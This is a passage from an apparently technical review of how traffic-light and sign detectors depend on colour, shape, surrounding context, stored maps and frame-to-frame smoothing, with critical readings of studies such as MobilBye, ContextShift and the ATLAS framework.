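Colour mattered least and local shape mattered most for every network in the table, but the effect of removing colour varied widely. MobileNetV3, a small network suited to limited hardware, lost 14% of its accuracy in greyscale, while EfficientNet lost about 1%.

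These networks had learned categories such as aeroplanes, knives and ovens, which come in many colours. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical images instead, converting the images to greyscale substantially reduced performance on most of the datasets, because the colour of tissue or skin helps with diagnosis. How much the same architecture relies on colour therefore depends on how well colour predicts the label in its training data. A network trained to tell red lights from green ones should rely on colour heavily, since the position of the lamp is almost the only other difference between them.

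Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing leaves some texture behind and that shuffling adds block edges not found in photographs, so part of the loss may come from the image looking unnatural. Greyscale is the cleanest of the three changes because it removes hue completely.

There is less evidence for detectors. *HiRISE* (2024), a paper about image sensors for small devices, tests YOLOv8 detectors on greyscale images of people, cyclists and street scenes filmed by drones. Detectors trained in colour lost 3.4% to 6.7% of their accuracy on greyscale images, while detectors retrained on greyscale lost only about 0.4% to 3.2%. The second range is closer to the value of the colour information itself, because the first also includes the loss caused by having learned to depend on colour. Training with random colour changes should also reduce that dependence.

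Recolouring tests the detector with a wrong colour instead of none. In *Effects of Real-Life Traffic Sign Alteration on YOLOv7*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023) ran a YOLOv7 detector on altered traffic signs. It detected a green octagon with the word STOP as a stop sign, with a confidence above 80%. The detector may still have used colour. It had only four classes to choose from (traffic lights, stop signs, pedestrian crossings and speed limits), and only stop signs are octagonal, so shape and lettering could have outweighed the wrong colour. The study was also small, with nine stop signs in the ordinary test set.

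*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a related test with generated images of stop signs, each lacking one feature. When the text was missing, only 19% of answers from 100 human participants still identified a stop sign. The paper concludes that recognition models depend more on shape and colour. However, its score for the models is defined as the share of images still recognised as stop signs, and that score was 62% without the shape and 69% without the colour. Read literally, these scores mean that the models usually recognised the sign when either feature was missing, so they are poor support for the conclusion.

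Neither greyscale detectors nor green stop signs reveal how a system reads a traffic light. A direct test would recolour the lit lamp and leave it in place, so that a green lamp shone from the top of the housing. If the output followed the hue, colour would be the stronger cue, and if it stayed at red, position would be. Evaluators often leave such changes out as unrealistic. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026), for example, excludes hue shifts from its robustness test on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, because they produce things like unnatural skin tones. That is a sensible choice for measuring everyday performance, but it leaves the dependence on colour unmeasured. (Language-based driving models name the colour in words, which makes their errors easier to count: in *VLADriveBench* (2026), one of them was right about nearby red lights only 54% of the time when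 it mentioned them.)

### Recoloured signs and the Mobileye 630 PRO

Colour is partly redundant on a sign, unlike on a traffic light, and at least one commercial sign reader, the Mobileye 630 PRO, has accepted signs in the wrong colours. It is a windscreen camera with a small display that warns the driver but does not steer or brake. It was on the market by 2019, so newer cameras may not match the results below.

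In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) projected speed limit signs onto a white screen and drove a Renault Captur fitted with the device towards it at about 25 km/h. The device accepted every recoloured sign, including a black-and-white one, but rejected every sign whose outline was changed to a triangle, rectangle, pentagon, hexagon, star, arrow or irregular polygon.

They also projected 21 speed limits, most of which no road authority would post. The device ignored 15 of them, but it displayed 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. It apparently matched these to the closest sign it could recognise. In a final demonstration, a drone carried the projector into a street with a 30 km/h limit, and the device displayed the projected limit of 90.

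Three years later, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) added a test of context in *bAdvertisement*. They projected signs onto the leaves of a tree, and the device recognised them. They also changed 35 to 30 in a lottery advertisement's row of winning numbers, because the device did not recognise a limit of 35, and stuck the advertisement on the back of a car in a closed car park. The device, in a second car following behind, displayed a limit of 30 km/h. On another run it displayed 50, a number from the original advertisement. The reading of 50 matters more for ordinary driving because that number had not been altered.

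From these results, the 2022 paper concludes that the device classifies signs by shape and takes neither colour nor context into account. However, the trials show only that the device could accept a sign without the right colour or a normal setting, and a few acceptances are enough to show that. Both cues may still have influenced its decisions. If the device added up evidence from shape, colour and setting, it might have accepted a sharp projected sign on shape alone but still needed colour to accept a faded or distant one.

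The paper also does not give the number of drives for the colour and tree tests. It shows three recoloured signs as examples. If the device had accepted all three, each shown once, its true rejection rate for recoloured signs could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. Twenty acceptances in a row would lower that limit to 14%. The 2022 colour test also used the same car, speed, screen and projector distance as the 2019 test, so it may be the same experiment and not a second confirmation.

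A better test would compare, over many drives, how far away the device first detects a sign in its true colours and in false ones. Nassi and colleagues had already measured detection distance for signs of different sizes in 2019. To test context, they could have projected the same sign at the same spot with a post and a plain background behind it, and then with leaves. The tree changed the background, but the sign was still in front of a car driving straight towards it, which is a normal setting for a sign. Even a clear result for colour might reflect the camera and not the classifier, since some driver-assistance cameras measure only red and overall brightness.

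The paper extends its claim to "many state-of-the-art object detectors", but supports this with only a few pictures. In one, a detector accepts a grey phantom sign, and in another, a detector marks the people in a bus advertisement as pedestrians. The losses in the *HiRISE* greyscale test count against the part of the claim about colour, because a detector that did not use colour would have lost nothing.

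## How the surroundings influence a detector

In most modern networks, pixels well outside the box that a detector draws around a traffic light can also raise or lower the detection's score.

### From distant pixels to a score

A convolutional network calculates each value in its first layer from a small square of pixels, often 3 × 3. Each value in the second layer comes from a 3 × 3 square of first-layer values, so it depends on 5 × 5 pixels of the image. The square of pixels that a value depends on is called its receptive field. After three such layers the receptive field is 7 × 7, an example that *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) uses to introduce the idea.

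Most networks also shrink the grid of values between layers, so neighbouring values lie further apart in the image and each later layer widens the receptive field by more. If every layer halves the grid, the field is 3 pixels wide after one layer, then 7, 15, 31 and 63. A lamp 100 metres away was about 5 pixels wide in the LISA camera's images, so 63 pixels cover nearly four metres at that distance. That is enough to include the housing, part of the pole and perhaps a second light. Deeper networks can cover the whole image.

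*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that the influence of these pixels falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve, and that the effective area is only a fraction of the full square. This is partly because central pixels have more routes to the output. In a single row of pixels with three layers, the middle pixel has seven routes and the outermost pixel has only one. A pole next to the light is therefore usually more likely to affect the score than a shop across the street.

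Cropping an object does not always remove the influence of its surroundings. *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2022) distinguishes three designs. The early detector R-CNN crops each candidate region from the photograph before the network processes it, so nothing outside the crop can affect the predicted class. Faster R-CNN crops from the network's internal grid of values, where the values inside the crop already depend on the surroundings. YOLO does not crop at all.

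Transformers combine information from distant parts of an image more directly, through a mechanism called attention. The network represents each part of the image as a list of numbers and calculates a weight for every pair of parts from how well their numbers match. It then gives each part a new list, which is a weighted average of the lists for all the parts. If the part with the lamp puts 70% of its weight on itself, 20% on a second light across the junction and 10% on the road, the second light supplies a fifth of the average in one step, however far away it is. The weights depend on the image, so they can differ greatly between photographs. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) describes a variant in the detector Deformable DETR that needs less computation because it samples only a few positions for each calculation, though these can still lie outside the object.

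### How companions become evidence

Through these routes, the surroundings can influence the detector, but whether they do depends on training. Training rewards a network for using any part of the surroundings that helps predict the label, such as the pole under a traffic light.

Kayhan and van Gemert use a deliberately artificial test to show how strongly the surroundings can influence a network. A small network had to distinguish pullovers from shirts in the top left quarter of an image, while the other three quarters held different garments or nothing. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the three designs.

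| Surroundings | Crop from image | Crop from internal grid | No crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 87.9 | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| Random garments | 87.9 | 86.7 | 83.7 |
| Usual companions 75% of the time | 87.9 | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| Always the same companions | 87.9 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Companions swapped after training | 87.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

In the last row, the networks had trained on images in which pullovers always appeared with one set of companions and shirts with another. The test images swapped the two sets. Guessing would have scored 50%, so scores near zero mean that the networks relied on the companions and practically ignored the garment. Real streets are less regular, and the row with 75% is probably closer to them. In that row, the companions added only one to four points over a black background.

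Cao and Johnson (2021), in *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors*, looked for learned associations between objects in detectors trained on COCO. They started from an artificial image and changed its pixels until the detector gave a high score for one object at one place. Although they targeted only that object, others appeared too, such as broccoli near a carrot or a potted plant near a couch. Across 1,000 images per category, people appeared near more than 20% of beds, but beds rarely appeared near people. The additional objects also appeared in typical positions, such as surfboards below people and umbrellas above them.

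In the generated images, small objects had a clear outline and plenty of surroundings, while large ones broke up into parts and textures. Cao and Johnson conclude that detectors recognise small objects, which would include most traffic lights, mainly by shape and context. However, they tested only the role of texture numerically. When they replaced the texture of real objects, scores fell more for large objects than for small ones. Their claim about context rests on looking at the generated images, which show what a detector associates with an object but not how much it needs those cues.

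### Why earlier measurements seem to disagree

In *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection*, Barnea and Ben-Shahar (2017) calculated how much a finished detector could gain from perfect knowledge of the other objects in the image. They grouped detections by confidence and by whether some relation held, such as "the image has another suitcase", then ranked the groups by their ratio of true to false detections.

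Suppose a detector gives the same score to 50 real lights and 50 false ones. If 40 of the real lights and 10 of the false ones have a car below them, then 80% of the detections with a car below them are real, compared with 20% of the rest. Ranking the first group higher raises average precision. If 25 of each have a car below them, both groups are 50% real, so ranking one higher doesn't improve average precision.

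The possible gains were modest. On COCO, with Faster R-CNN, the best relation could add 5.5 points of AP (out of 100) for suitcases but only 1.5 for zebras. On KITTI, a set of road scenes, another detector could gain at most 0.7 points for cars, 1.8 for pedestrians and 1.6 for cyclists. One reason is that context can't correct a badly placed box. A car below a traffic light is about equally good evidence for a well-placed box and a slightly shifted one.

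In *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories*, Nemes and Jordan (2018) painted every object of one category grey and measured the effect on detection of the other categories. With Faster R-CNN, stop signs kept 98.9% of their average precision when all the people were grey and 99.3% when all the trucks were. Snowboards kept only 34.8% when the people were grey, but such large drops were exceptions, and Nemes and Jordan conclude that detectors usually do not depend strongly on other object categories.

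With the stop signs themselves painted grey, the detector still kept 57.5% of its AP for stop signs. The paint followed the outline of each sign and left a grey octagon, often on a post. The octagon may account for most of the remaining detections, so this result is not strong evidence that the detector used context.

Kayhan and van Gemert, by contrast, found large effects on COCO photographs. They blacked out everything except the object and then gradually restored the background. Accuracy peaked at 90.2% for Faster R-CNN and 87% for YOLO with 100 pixels of background on each side of the object, then fell slightly as they restored more. Some categories depended heavily on the background. Without it, Faster R-CNN's accuracy fell by 61% on bottles, and YOLO's fell by more than 65% on handbags and books.

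They also did the reverse and covered the object with a black rectangle. Both detectors could still classify a traffic light. They may have relied on the usual position of lights in a street, but a black upright rectangle on a pole also looks much like a traffic light that is switched off. YOLO also identified television screens 3.5% better when a black rectangle covered them, which supports this suspicion because a black rectangle looks like a dark screen.

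The tests disagree mostly because they changed different things. Barnea and Ben-Shahar added information to detectors that already received the whole image, so a small gain may mean that the detectors were already using that information. Nemes and Jordan removed one of COCO's 80 object categories at a time. These do not include roads, sky or poles, so a stop sign lost the trucks around it but kept its post and roadside. Kayhan and van Gemert removed all of these surroundings at once. A detector can work without any single element of the surroundings and still need some of them. How clearly the object is visible also matters, since by Bayes' rule a clear view of a stop sign can outweigh the evidence from almost any setting.

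A small road-related test adds little to this. In *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection*, Vonder Haar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on emergency vehicles and tested it on sets of 43 photographs. The detector found 34 of 54 vehicles (63%) in an ordinary set and 40 of 48 (83%) in a set where every photograph contained a building. The sets contained different photographs, so the second may have been easier. In a further set with both buildings and people, accuracy was 66%.

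### The design of ContextShift

ContextShift, published in June 2026, keeps the object and changes its surroundings, so the comparison is between versions of the same photograph. Zlotnikov and colleagues began with 4,952 photographs from COCO and altered them in three ways:

- They rotated, shrank, enlarged or moved one object and filled the hole it left with matching background.
- They replaced the background with a plain colour, a smooth gradient or blurry noise.
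- They cut out the objects and placed them in photographs of other real scenes.

The first two kinds make up the published collection of 131,885 images. According to the published counts, about 24,000 of these are unaltered copies for comparison, which leaves about 108,000 altered images. The collection does not include the real scenes, because the program combines them with the objects during the test.

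To choose the scenes, Zlotnikov and colleagues needed a number for how well an object suits a place. They used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

NPMI = log [P(object and scene) / (P(object) × P(scene))] / −log P(object and scene)

In an invented set of 1,000 photographs, 100 show a junction and 80 contain a traffic light. By chance alone, 8 would have both. If 50 have both, the fraction inside the first logarithm is 0.05 / 0.008 = 6.25, and the NPMI is about 0.61. If 8 have both, the NPMI is 0. If 100 photographs show kitchens and one of these contains a traffic light, the NPMI for lights and kitchens is about −0.30. The scale runs from −1, for things that never occur together, to 1, for things that always occur together.

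The real values come from about 1.8 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene, which another detector had searched for COCO's 80 object categories. Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) measures how strongly an object is associated with a kind of scene, not whether it could plausibly appear there, so a real traffic light in a car park may still get a low value.

The test covers five detectors of different designs. Faster R-CNN proposes regions and then classifies them, YOLO26M locates and classifies objects in one pass, and Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE are transformers.

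### More misses and fewer predictions

The largest effects came from real scenes. To test these, Zlotnikov and colleagues used 1,079 photographs, each with one labelled object, and placed each object in 30 scenes ranging from unsuitable to highly suitable. The table gives the average change from the original photographs.

| Detector | Missed objects | False positives | All predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
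| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | −44% |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | −31% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | −35% |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | −43% |
| YOLO26M | +159% | −48% | −36% |

The percentage increases in misses look dramatic partly because the detectors missed few objects to begin with. With one object per photograph, the figures for Faster R-CNN are consistent with a rise from roughly one miss in ten to roughly one in three, which is still a serious loss. Every design was affected, including the transformers, even though they attend to the whole image.

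Milder changes had smaller effects. Moving an object within its own photograph raised misses by 16% on average, and a plain-coloured background raised them by 13%. Rotating or shrinking the object nearly doubled misses or more than doubled them, but these changes also alter how the object looks, so the results are poor evidence about context.

Zlotnikov and colleagues then checked whether the detectors still produced boxes for the missed objects, but with lower scores. In the least suitable fifth of the scenes, the share of objects with any matching box fell by 22.5%, while the average score of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%. They conclude that the detectors mostly produce no candidate box for the objects they miss. If so, lowering the confidence threshold would recover only some of the misses.

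This contrast is weaker than it appears. A box had to score at least 0.01 to count, so a detection that dropped from 0.3 to 0.005 counts as absent. The average score also covers only objects that kept a box in both versions, which excludes the most affected objects. The practical result for a driving system is much the same, because no car could use a threshold as low as 0.01.

Detection worked best in scenes of intermediate suitability, where objects and places occur together about as often as chance predicts. The share of objects with a matching box fell by 3.6% there, compared with 9.9% in the most suitable fifth of scenes. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that a familiar scene creates narrow expectations about lighting, size and position, which a pasted object violates.

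### Pasted objects and ordinary photographs

The main objection is that pasting itself may make an object hard to detect. *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) reports an earlier experiment in which pasting objects into photographs changed detections even far from the pasted object. It lists the object's abrupt edges among the possible causes.

Zlotnikov and colleagues softened the edges, matched the brightness to the new scene and compared five versions of the procedure, from raw pasting to heavy blending. Unsuitable scenes caused more misses in all five versions, though the size of the effect varied. If pasting alone were responsible, the loss of matching boxes should be about the same in every scene, but in the figures above it was six times as large in the least suitable fifth of scenes as in the middle fifth. Pasting could still do more harm in unsuitable scenes, for instance if the light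 there comes from another direction.

In another control, Zlotnikov and colleagues sorted the scenes by how similar the words for object and scene were in spelling, which has nothing to do with vision. Misses still rose by 40% to 126%, with no clear pattern across the scenes. Much of the harm therefore comes from replacing the background at all, rather than from a mismatch between the object and the new scene.

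In a further check on 36,335 objects in unaltered COCO photographs, the detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the fifth with the least suitable surroundings than in the middle fifth, and 8% to 23% more in the fifth with the most suitable. Pasting can't explain this, but other differences might. Objects in odd places may be smaller or partly hidden, and busy streets, which suit cars and traffic lights, are full of small objects. People appear nearly everywhere, so their NPMI will often be near zero, and detectors have also trained on many examples of them. The check makes it more believable that context matters outside the laboratory, but it gives weaker support for the peak in the middle.

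The 30 categories in the test with real scenes include traffic lights but not stop signs. The results combine all the categories, so they do not show how much worse the detectors became at finding traffic lights. Lights probably contributed little to the combined results, since few photographs of a junction with a light have no labelled car or person.

Pasting also degrades small lights more than large ones. The standard procedure trims one pixel from the edge of each cut-out to remove traces of the old background. A light of 3 × 10 pixels would shrink to 1 × 8 and lose nearly three quarters of its area. If the detector then missed the light, that would be little evidence of an effect of context, because the trimming could have caused the miss.

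### Training with changed backgrounds

If detectors rely on familiar surroundings because the training images contain them, training on unfamiliar surroundings should help. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained eight versions of YOLO26M, each on COCO's 118,000 training images plus about 11,000 images with one kind of alteration. On 990 unaltered photographs, all eight missed 9% to 22% fewer objects than a version trained without the altered images. The added images did not reduce accuracy on normal scenes.

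Training a detector with swapped backgrounds helps it less on changed scenes than Zlotnikov and colleagues claim. They report a gain of 11.3 percentage points on other kinds of change, but they averaged the retrained detector's scores over four kinds of change and the original's over five. The fifth was swapped backgrounds, by far the hardest. Over the same four kinds, the gain is about 0.8 points. On swapped backgrounds, the score rose from 0.346 to 0.385, where 1 means the detector is as accurate as on unaltered photographs.

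The retrained detectors also made many more predictions. Training with swapped backgrounds increased the number of predictions on unaltered photographs by 36%, while missed objects fell from about 12 to 10 per 100 photographs. Even if all of the original detector's predictions had been correct detections of these objects, this would mean about 30 additional predictions for every two newly found objects. Some of the additional predictions may be correct detections of other objects in the same photographs, but the published comparison does not list false positives. A developer who wants fewer false detections of traffic lights would need the number of false positives before using this training method.

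### Why this does not explain the red flag

ContextShift plausibly explains why a detector misses a real traffic light in an unusual place. It is much less useful for explaining why a detector mistakes a red flag for a light, because the test uses only genuine objects and never puts a lookalike where a traffic light would normally be.

The fall in false positives doesn't fill this gap. Zlotnikov and colleagues chose only scenes without detectable objects so that they could attribute each detection to the pasted object. Such scenes contain less that a detector could mistake for an object. When the original background stayed in place, false positives changed less, ranging from a 6% rise for rotated objects to a 20% fall for moved ones.

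Familiar surroundings can probably cause false positives too. *Hallucination In Object Detection* (2021) tested three detectors on finding individual bicycle parts in photographs where some of the parts were missing. The detectors sometimes reported a missing part where it should have been. A detector might similarly report a traffic light above a stop line because lights usually hang there. But the experiment did not separate the influence of the other parts from that of the position in the image, and it did not put a similar-looking object where the part was missing. Pasting the same red flag above a junction and above a field, then comparing the number of false traffic light detections, would show how much the setting contributes.

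## Maps, tracking and plausibility checks

Many driving systems also add context outside the detector, in separate steps whose numbers engineers can read and change. A typical system has a map of every traffic light's position. The system calculates where each light should appear in the camera image, looks for it there, and combines several frames to determine its state. The map also records which lights apply to the planned route.

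Fairfield and Urmson (2011), in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, described an early version of this approach, for which they mapped more than 4,000 lights. Two later examples are Autoware, which is open-source driving software, and the ATLAS framework, which Polley, Polley and colleagues (2025), in *The ATLAS of Traffic Lights*, ran on a research car in Karlsruhe. (Baidu's Apollo is another large open-source system, but Burnett, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Zeus*, noted that nobody had yet published a summary of the whole system.)

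### From the map to the image

The position of a light in the image follows from similar triangles:

offset in pixels = focal length in pixels × offset in metres / distance in metres

For a level camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a light 5 metres above the camera and 60 metres away appears about 167 pixels above the horizon (2,000 × 5 / 60). At that distance, a housing 0.3 metres wide appears 10 pixels wide.

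The calculation is only as accurate as the car's estimate of its own position and heading. A heading error of 1 degree shifts the expected position of the light by 2,000 × tan 1°, or about 35 pixels, at any distance. That is three and a half times the width of the housing at 60 metres and seven times its width at 120 metres, where the light appears smaller. The shift from a position error grows as the car gets closer. If the car is half a metre to the left of where it believes it is, the light shifts by 17 pixels at 60 metres and by 67 pixels at 15 metres.

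The search region therefore has to be larger than the light. According to Polley and colleagues, Fairfield and Urmson searched a region three times the size of the projected light. At 60 metres that leaves a margin of 10 pixels on each side, enough for a heading error of about 0.3 degrees. Autoware lets developers set the expected errors. Its defaults are total ranges of 1 degree for heading, or half a degree each way, and half a metre for sideways position. With the example camera, these add about 26 pixels on each side of the housing at 60 metres. A heading error of 1 degree would leave the light almost entirely outside the region. Larger margins would prevent that but would also include more red objects that are not traffic lights.

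Mistakes in the map have the same effect as mistakes in the projection. Autoware stores each light as a line along the bottom edge of the housing, with labels for its height and type. Autoware's *category traffic light*, a guide for map makers, warns that the map-based detector skips any light without a type label. A clerical error can therefore cause the system to miss a light even if the camera shows it clearly.

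The light also has to be in the camera's view. The main camera on the Karlsruhe car covers 39 degrees vertically, so if it points level, a light 5 metres above it leaves the top of the image about 14 metres away. The ATLAS framework runs a second camera stream for this reason, using a telephoto camera for distant lights and switching to a wide-angle one within 10 metres of the junction.

### Matching detections to mapped lights

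An archived Autoware design by TIER IV, a company that develops the software, passes a rough region from the map to a second detector that finds the exact box, because calibration errors sometimes make projection alone inaccurate. The ATLAS framework instead runs its detector on the whole image, then extends a line from the camera through the centre of each detected box into the three-dimensional map. It accepts a match with a mapped light only if the line passes less than 2 metres from that light.

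Matching every detection to its nearest mapped light can go wrong when the car's estimated position is off. If two lights are 3 metres apart, side by side, and the error makes both appear 1.8 metres too far left, the detection of the right-hand light is only 1.2 metres from the left-hand map position and 1.8 metres from its own. Both detections would then be matched to the left-hand light. Polley and colleagues instead choose the one-to-one matching with the smallest total distance. Here they would choose the correct pairing, which adds up to 3.6 metres, over the swapped one, which adds up to 6 metres. This protection depends on detecting both lights. If a lorry hides the left-hand light, the remaining detection is matched to the wrong map position.

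The map also stores the arrow shown by each light and groups the lights that control the same movement. The planner finds the relevant lights by looking up the group for its route, so it doesn't need to read road arrows. If a detected arrow differs from the one in the map, the framework halves the weight of that detection. Similarly, Autoware's planner receives one state for each direction at a junction, however many lights display it, according to ROS's *autoware_perception_msgs*.

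An older method, which Polley and colleagues attribute to Possatti and colleagues, recorded only the lights that mattered on the routes driven during mapping, so a car that took a different turn had no valid information about which lights applied to it. A complete map can also be wrong about which lights apply if a road authority converts a through lane into a turning lane and leaves the lights where they were. Every detection would still match the map, but the car might obey the wrong group of lights.

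### Smoothing over frames

A detector that is right in most frames can still flicker between states, and a car that acted on every frame would brake and accelerate with each change. The ATLAS framework keeps the last nine detections of each light and weights each one by the detector's confidence, reduced steadily to zero over three seconds. It then picks the state with the largest total weight. If all nine have equal confidence, a new state needs about five detections to win.

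Smoothing is very effective against random errors. If a detector got the state wrong in 5% of frames, independently each time, a majority of nine frames would be wrong only about once in 30,000 cases. But errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent. An overexposed red lamp that looks yellow in one frame will probably look yellow in the next eight, and the moon stays in view for minutes. Smoothing could have suppressed the flickering lights that a Tesla displayed for a shop flag, but it could not have corrected a steady misreading.

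Buffering detections also delays the recognition of real changes. Polley and colleagues measured 81 milliseconds from image to processed detection and another 103 for the new state to outweigh the old one, for a total of 184. A car at 50 km/h travels about 2.6 metres in that time. The worst delay was 381 milliseconds, or 5.3 metres, at a junction where only the wide-angle camera could see the single light. Both delays are short compared with human reactions, but a longer buffer or a slower camera would lengthen them.

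The delay can differ by colour. Schmidt and colleagues, whose system needs no map, use only three frames. They weight the newest frame by 3, the one before by 2 and the oldest by 1, and multiply by 3 for red, 2 for green and 1 for yellow. After two green frames, a single red frame scores 9 against 6, so the output turns red at once. After two red frames, a single green frame scores 6 against 9, so the output stays red until a second green arrives. However, one false red frame is enough to produce a stop signal, though only for one frame. Yellow gets less weight than green, so the system also reacts a frame late when a green light turns yellow, which seems hard to justify on safety grounds.

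Flashing lights need a different treatment, because a filter that removes brief changes can also remove the flashing. *aUToLights* (Wu, Amenta and colleagues, 2023) uses a hidden Markov model to handle flashing lights and brief obstructions. The model combines the evidence from each frame with the probability that one state follows another.

Adding memory inside the neural network has worked less well. Björnsson and Westerberg (2021), in *Modelling temporal context for traffic light recognition using RNNs*, added recurrent layers, which carry information from one frame to the next, to a YOLOv4 detector. On the DriveU dataset, the ordinary detector did better than every version with memory. However, the versions with memory had to be trained on sequences of frames, and some of them beat the ordinary detector when it was trained the same way. Training on sequences may have hurt performance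 more than the memory helped. DriveU's frame rate of 15 per second can't have helped either, because it leaves large jumps between frames.

### Default states

A system also needs a rule for when it cannot determine the state of a light. Fairfield and Urmson's system treated the light as yellow in this case, while the ATLAS framework treats it as red.

Zeus, the University of Toronto student team's car in a 2019 competition, had a stricter rule. It assumed that every light was red and drove on only when it had detected all the relevant lights at the junction as green. Burnett and colleagues call this very cautious but report that the car stopped at every red light in the competition.

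Requiring two lights to look green before the car proceeds makes it run fewer reds but stop needlessly more often. Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector recognises a green light as green 95% of the time and mistakes a red light for green 2% of the time. With one light, the car stops needlessly at 5% of greens and drives through 2% of reds. If both lights must look green and their errors are independent, these rates become 9.75% and 0.04%. If low sun behind the junction affects both lights in the same way, the errors are no longer independent and much of the safety gain disappears, while a light hidden by a tree can still make the car stop needlessly.

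The ATLAS framework avoids some of these needless stops by giving each group of lights the state of its most confidently classified light. One clear view is then enough to classify the group, but a confident mistake about one light can give the whole group the wrong state.

Zeus also had a timer that limited its wait at any set of lights to 60 seconds. This kept it from getting stuck during the competition, and Burnett and colleagues consider such rules important to its victory. On a public road, the same timer could make a car drive through a red light that lasts longer than 60 seconds.

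A default for missing information does not help when the detector gives a wrong answer instead of none. The Zeus team trained its detector only on red and green lights, so the detector's output for an unlit lamp was close to random. The team's test for flashing red lights therefore failed. It looked for a light that was red in 35% to 65% of the last 20 detections, but if a lamp is lit half the time and the detector labels half of the dark frames red, the light appears red 75% of the time and counts as steady. The team tried a hand-written check for unlit lamps, found it unreliable in changing light, and switched it off. Zeus instead treated flashing red as steady red and drove on after 5 seconds. Burnett and colleagues concluded that "off" should have been a state in the training data.

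Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page of the Model S manual, says that by default the car slows for every light it detects, including green ones. It then stops unless the driver presses the accelerator or a car in front goes through first. A false green therefore does little harm as long as the driver is attentive, but the manual warns that stopping at a green light can cause a collision.

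### Errors the checks remove and errors they add

A map check would remove most of the false lights that drivers have filmed. At 60 metres, the ATLAS framework's 2-metre tolerance corresponds to a circle with a radius of 67 pixels in the example camera, which covers about 0.6% of a 1,920 × 1,200-pixel image. The moon above a highway, a flag at a petrol station and the lights on a truck would nearly always fall outside this circle, because no mapped light is nearby.

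Tracking how a detected light moves in the image can catch some of the same errors without a map. As the car drives from 60 to 30 metres away, a real traffic light 5 metres above the camera rises from 167 to 333 pixels above the horizon and doubles in size. The moon stays at the same height and size. The lights on a truck ahead stay roughly the same size, and their calculated position moves down the road with the truck.

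A red object close to a mapped light is a harder case. The ATLAS test measures only how close the line of sight comes to the light, so a red shop sign 40 metres behind the junction can pass the test. If the system also detects the real light, that detection should usually be the closer match. If the real light is dim or hidden, the sign can take its place, and the map then makes the error look more credible. The tolerance also matters for deliberate deception. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), which tested printed patches against this framework, notes that slightly misplaced boxes still pass.

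Temporary lights at roadworks are the clearest example of a map check causing an error. The light is real and in force, but it isn't on any map, so the check discards it as it would the moon. If a road crew removes a light that is still on the map, the car may wait for it to turn green. Burnett and colleagues could assume that their competition map had no major mistakes, but they point out that a system for a whole city would have to look for inconsistencies such as new construction zones.

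### Driving with or without a stored map

One argument for a stored map is that the car must detect traffic lights from far away. Polley and colleagues want the car to brake for a red light as gently as a human driver, at 1 metre per second squared, which takes 96 metres from 50 km/h. At that distance, a traffic light's housing is about 6 pixels wide in their example camera's image. *D2HDMap* (2026) also describes maps as useful for adding information at distances where sensors perform poorly, but acknowledges that its own method depends on an accurate estimate of the car's position.

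Maps also help when the detector misses a light. Without a map, the system can't distinguish a missed light from a road with no light. If a map marks a light and the detector finds nothing in the search region, the system has reason to slow down and can assume the light is red. Tesla relies mainly on cameras and warns that even its latest maps lack some lights and stop signs, so the car may ignore a junction hidden behind a tree or a large vehicle.

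*TF-Lane* (2026) cites high subscription fees and slow updates as drawbacks of such maps, and Schmidt and colleagues add that errors in the car's position distort the projection. In *Generalized Traffic Light Classification Architecture*, a forum discussion about Autoware, one participant proposed giving the detector the whole image so that it could find newly installed lights and those at roadworks. This would also make the system less dependent on search regions, which had proved unreliable.

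The published results do not settle the dispute. A vehicle using the ATLAS framework drove for 230 minutes in Karlsruhe without the safety driver having to correct its decisions at traffic lights. The true failure rate could still be as high as one every 77 minutes, at 95% confidence. In a closer check of 10 minutes, the framework's output agreed with human labels 99.33% of the time within 120 metres of the light, and Polley and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.67% to delay. They found two brief errors, both further away, at junctions with a single, partly hidden light. They credit the buffer with most of the stability but report no drive without the buffer or without the map, so the gain from each is unknown.

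Zou and colleagues compared four ways of working out relevance without a stored map. One is the arrow-matching method from *TLD-READY*. Two others, TopoPoint and One-Stage, use the camera images to predict which light belongs to which lane. The fourth, their own model, directly predicts a verdict for each manoeuvre.

| Method | False go | False stop |
|---|---|---|
| TLD-READY | 30.2% | 1.2% |
| TopoPoint | 52.3% | 1.0% |
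| One-Stage | 57.2% | 1.4% |
| Direct prediction | 13.7% | 4.2% |

About 24% of the labels are "stop", so 1,000 verdicts would include roughly 72 false gos and 9 false stops with TLD-READY, compared with 33 and 32 with direct prediction. Direct prediction makes only a fifth fewer errors in total, but less than half as many false gos, which are the dangerous ones. Part of the difference may come from the test, because Zou and colleagues had to convert the other methods' output into their own format. Their labels also count a manoeuvre as "go" when no light can be reliably linked to it, which is the reverse of the rule on Zeus. Even the lowest of these error rates would be far too high for a driverless car.

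Some designs combine the two approaches. *Coherent Online Road Topology Estimation and Reasoning with Standard-Definition Maps* (2025) starts from a simpler, less precise map and uses the car's cameras to predict the lanes, the lights and the links between them. Zhao and colleagues describe a wider move from fixed maps towards maps that are updated during driving. Such a system still needs a rule for lights that the camera detects but the map lacks. It could stop the car for an unmapped red light but never enter a junction on the basis of an unmapped green one. That would handle most roadworks safely, but it would bring back some of the needless braking for red flags and signs that the map had prevented.

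## Vision-language and end-to-end driving models

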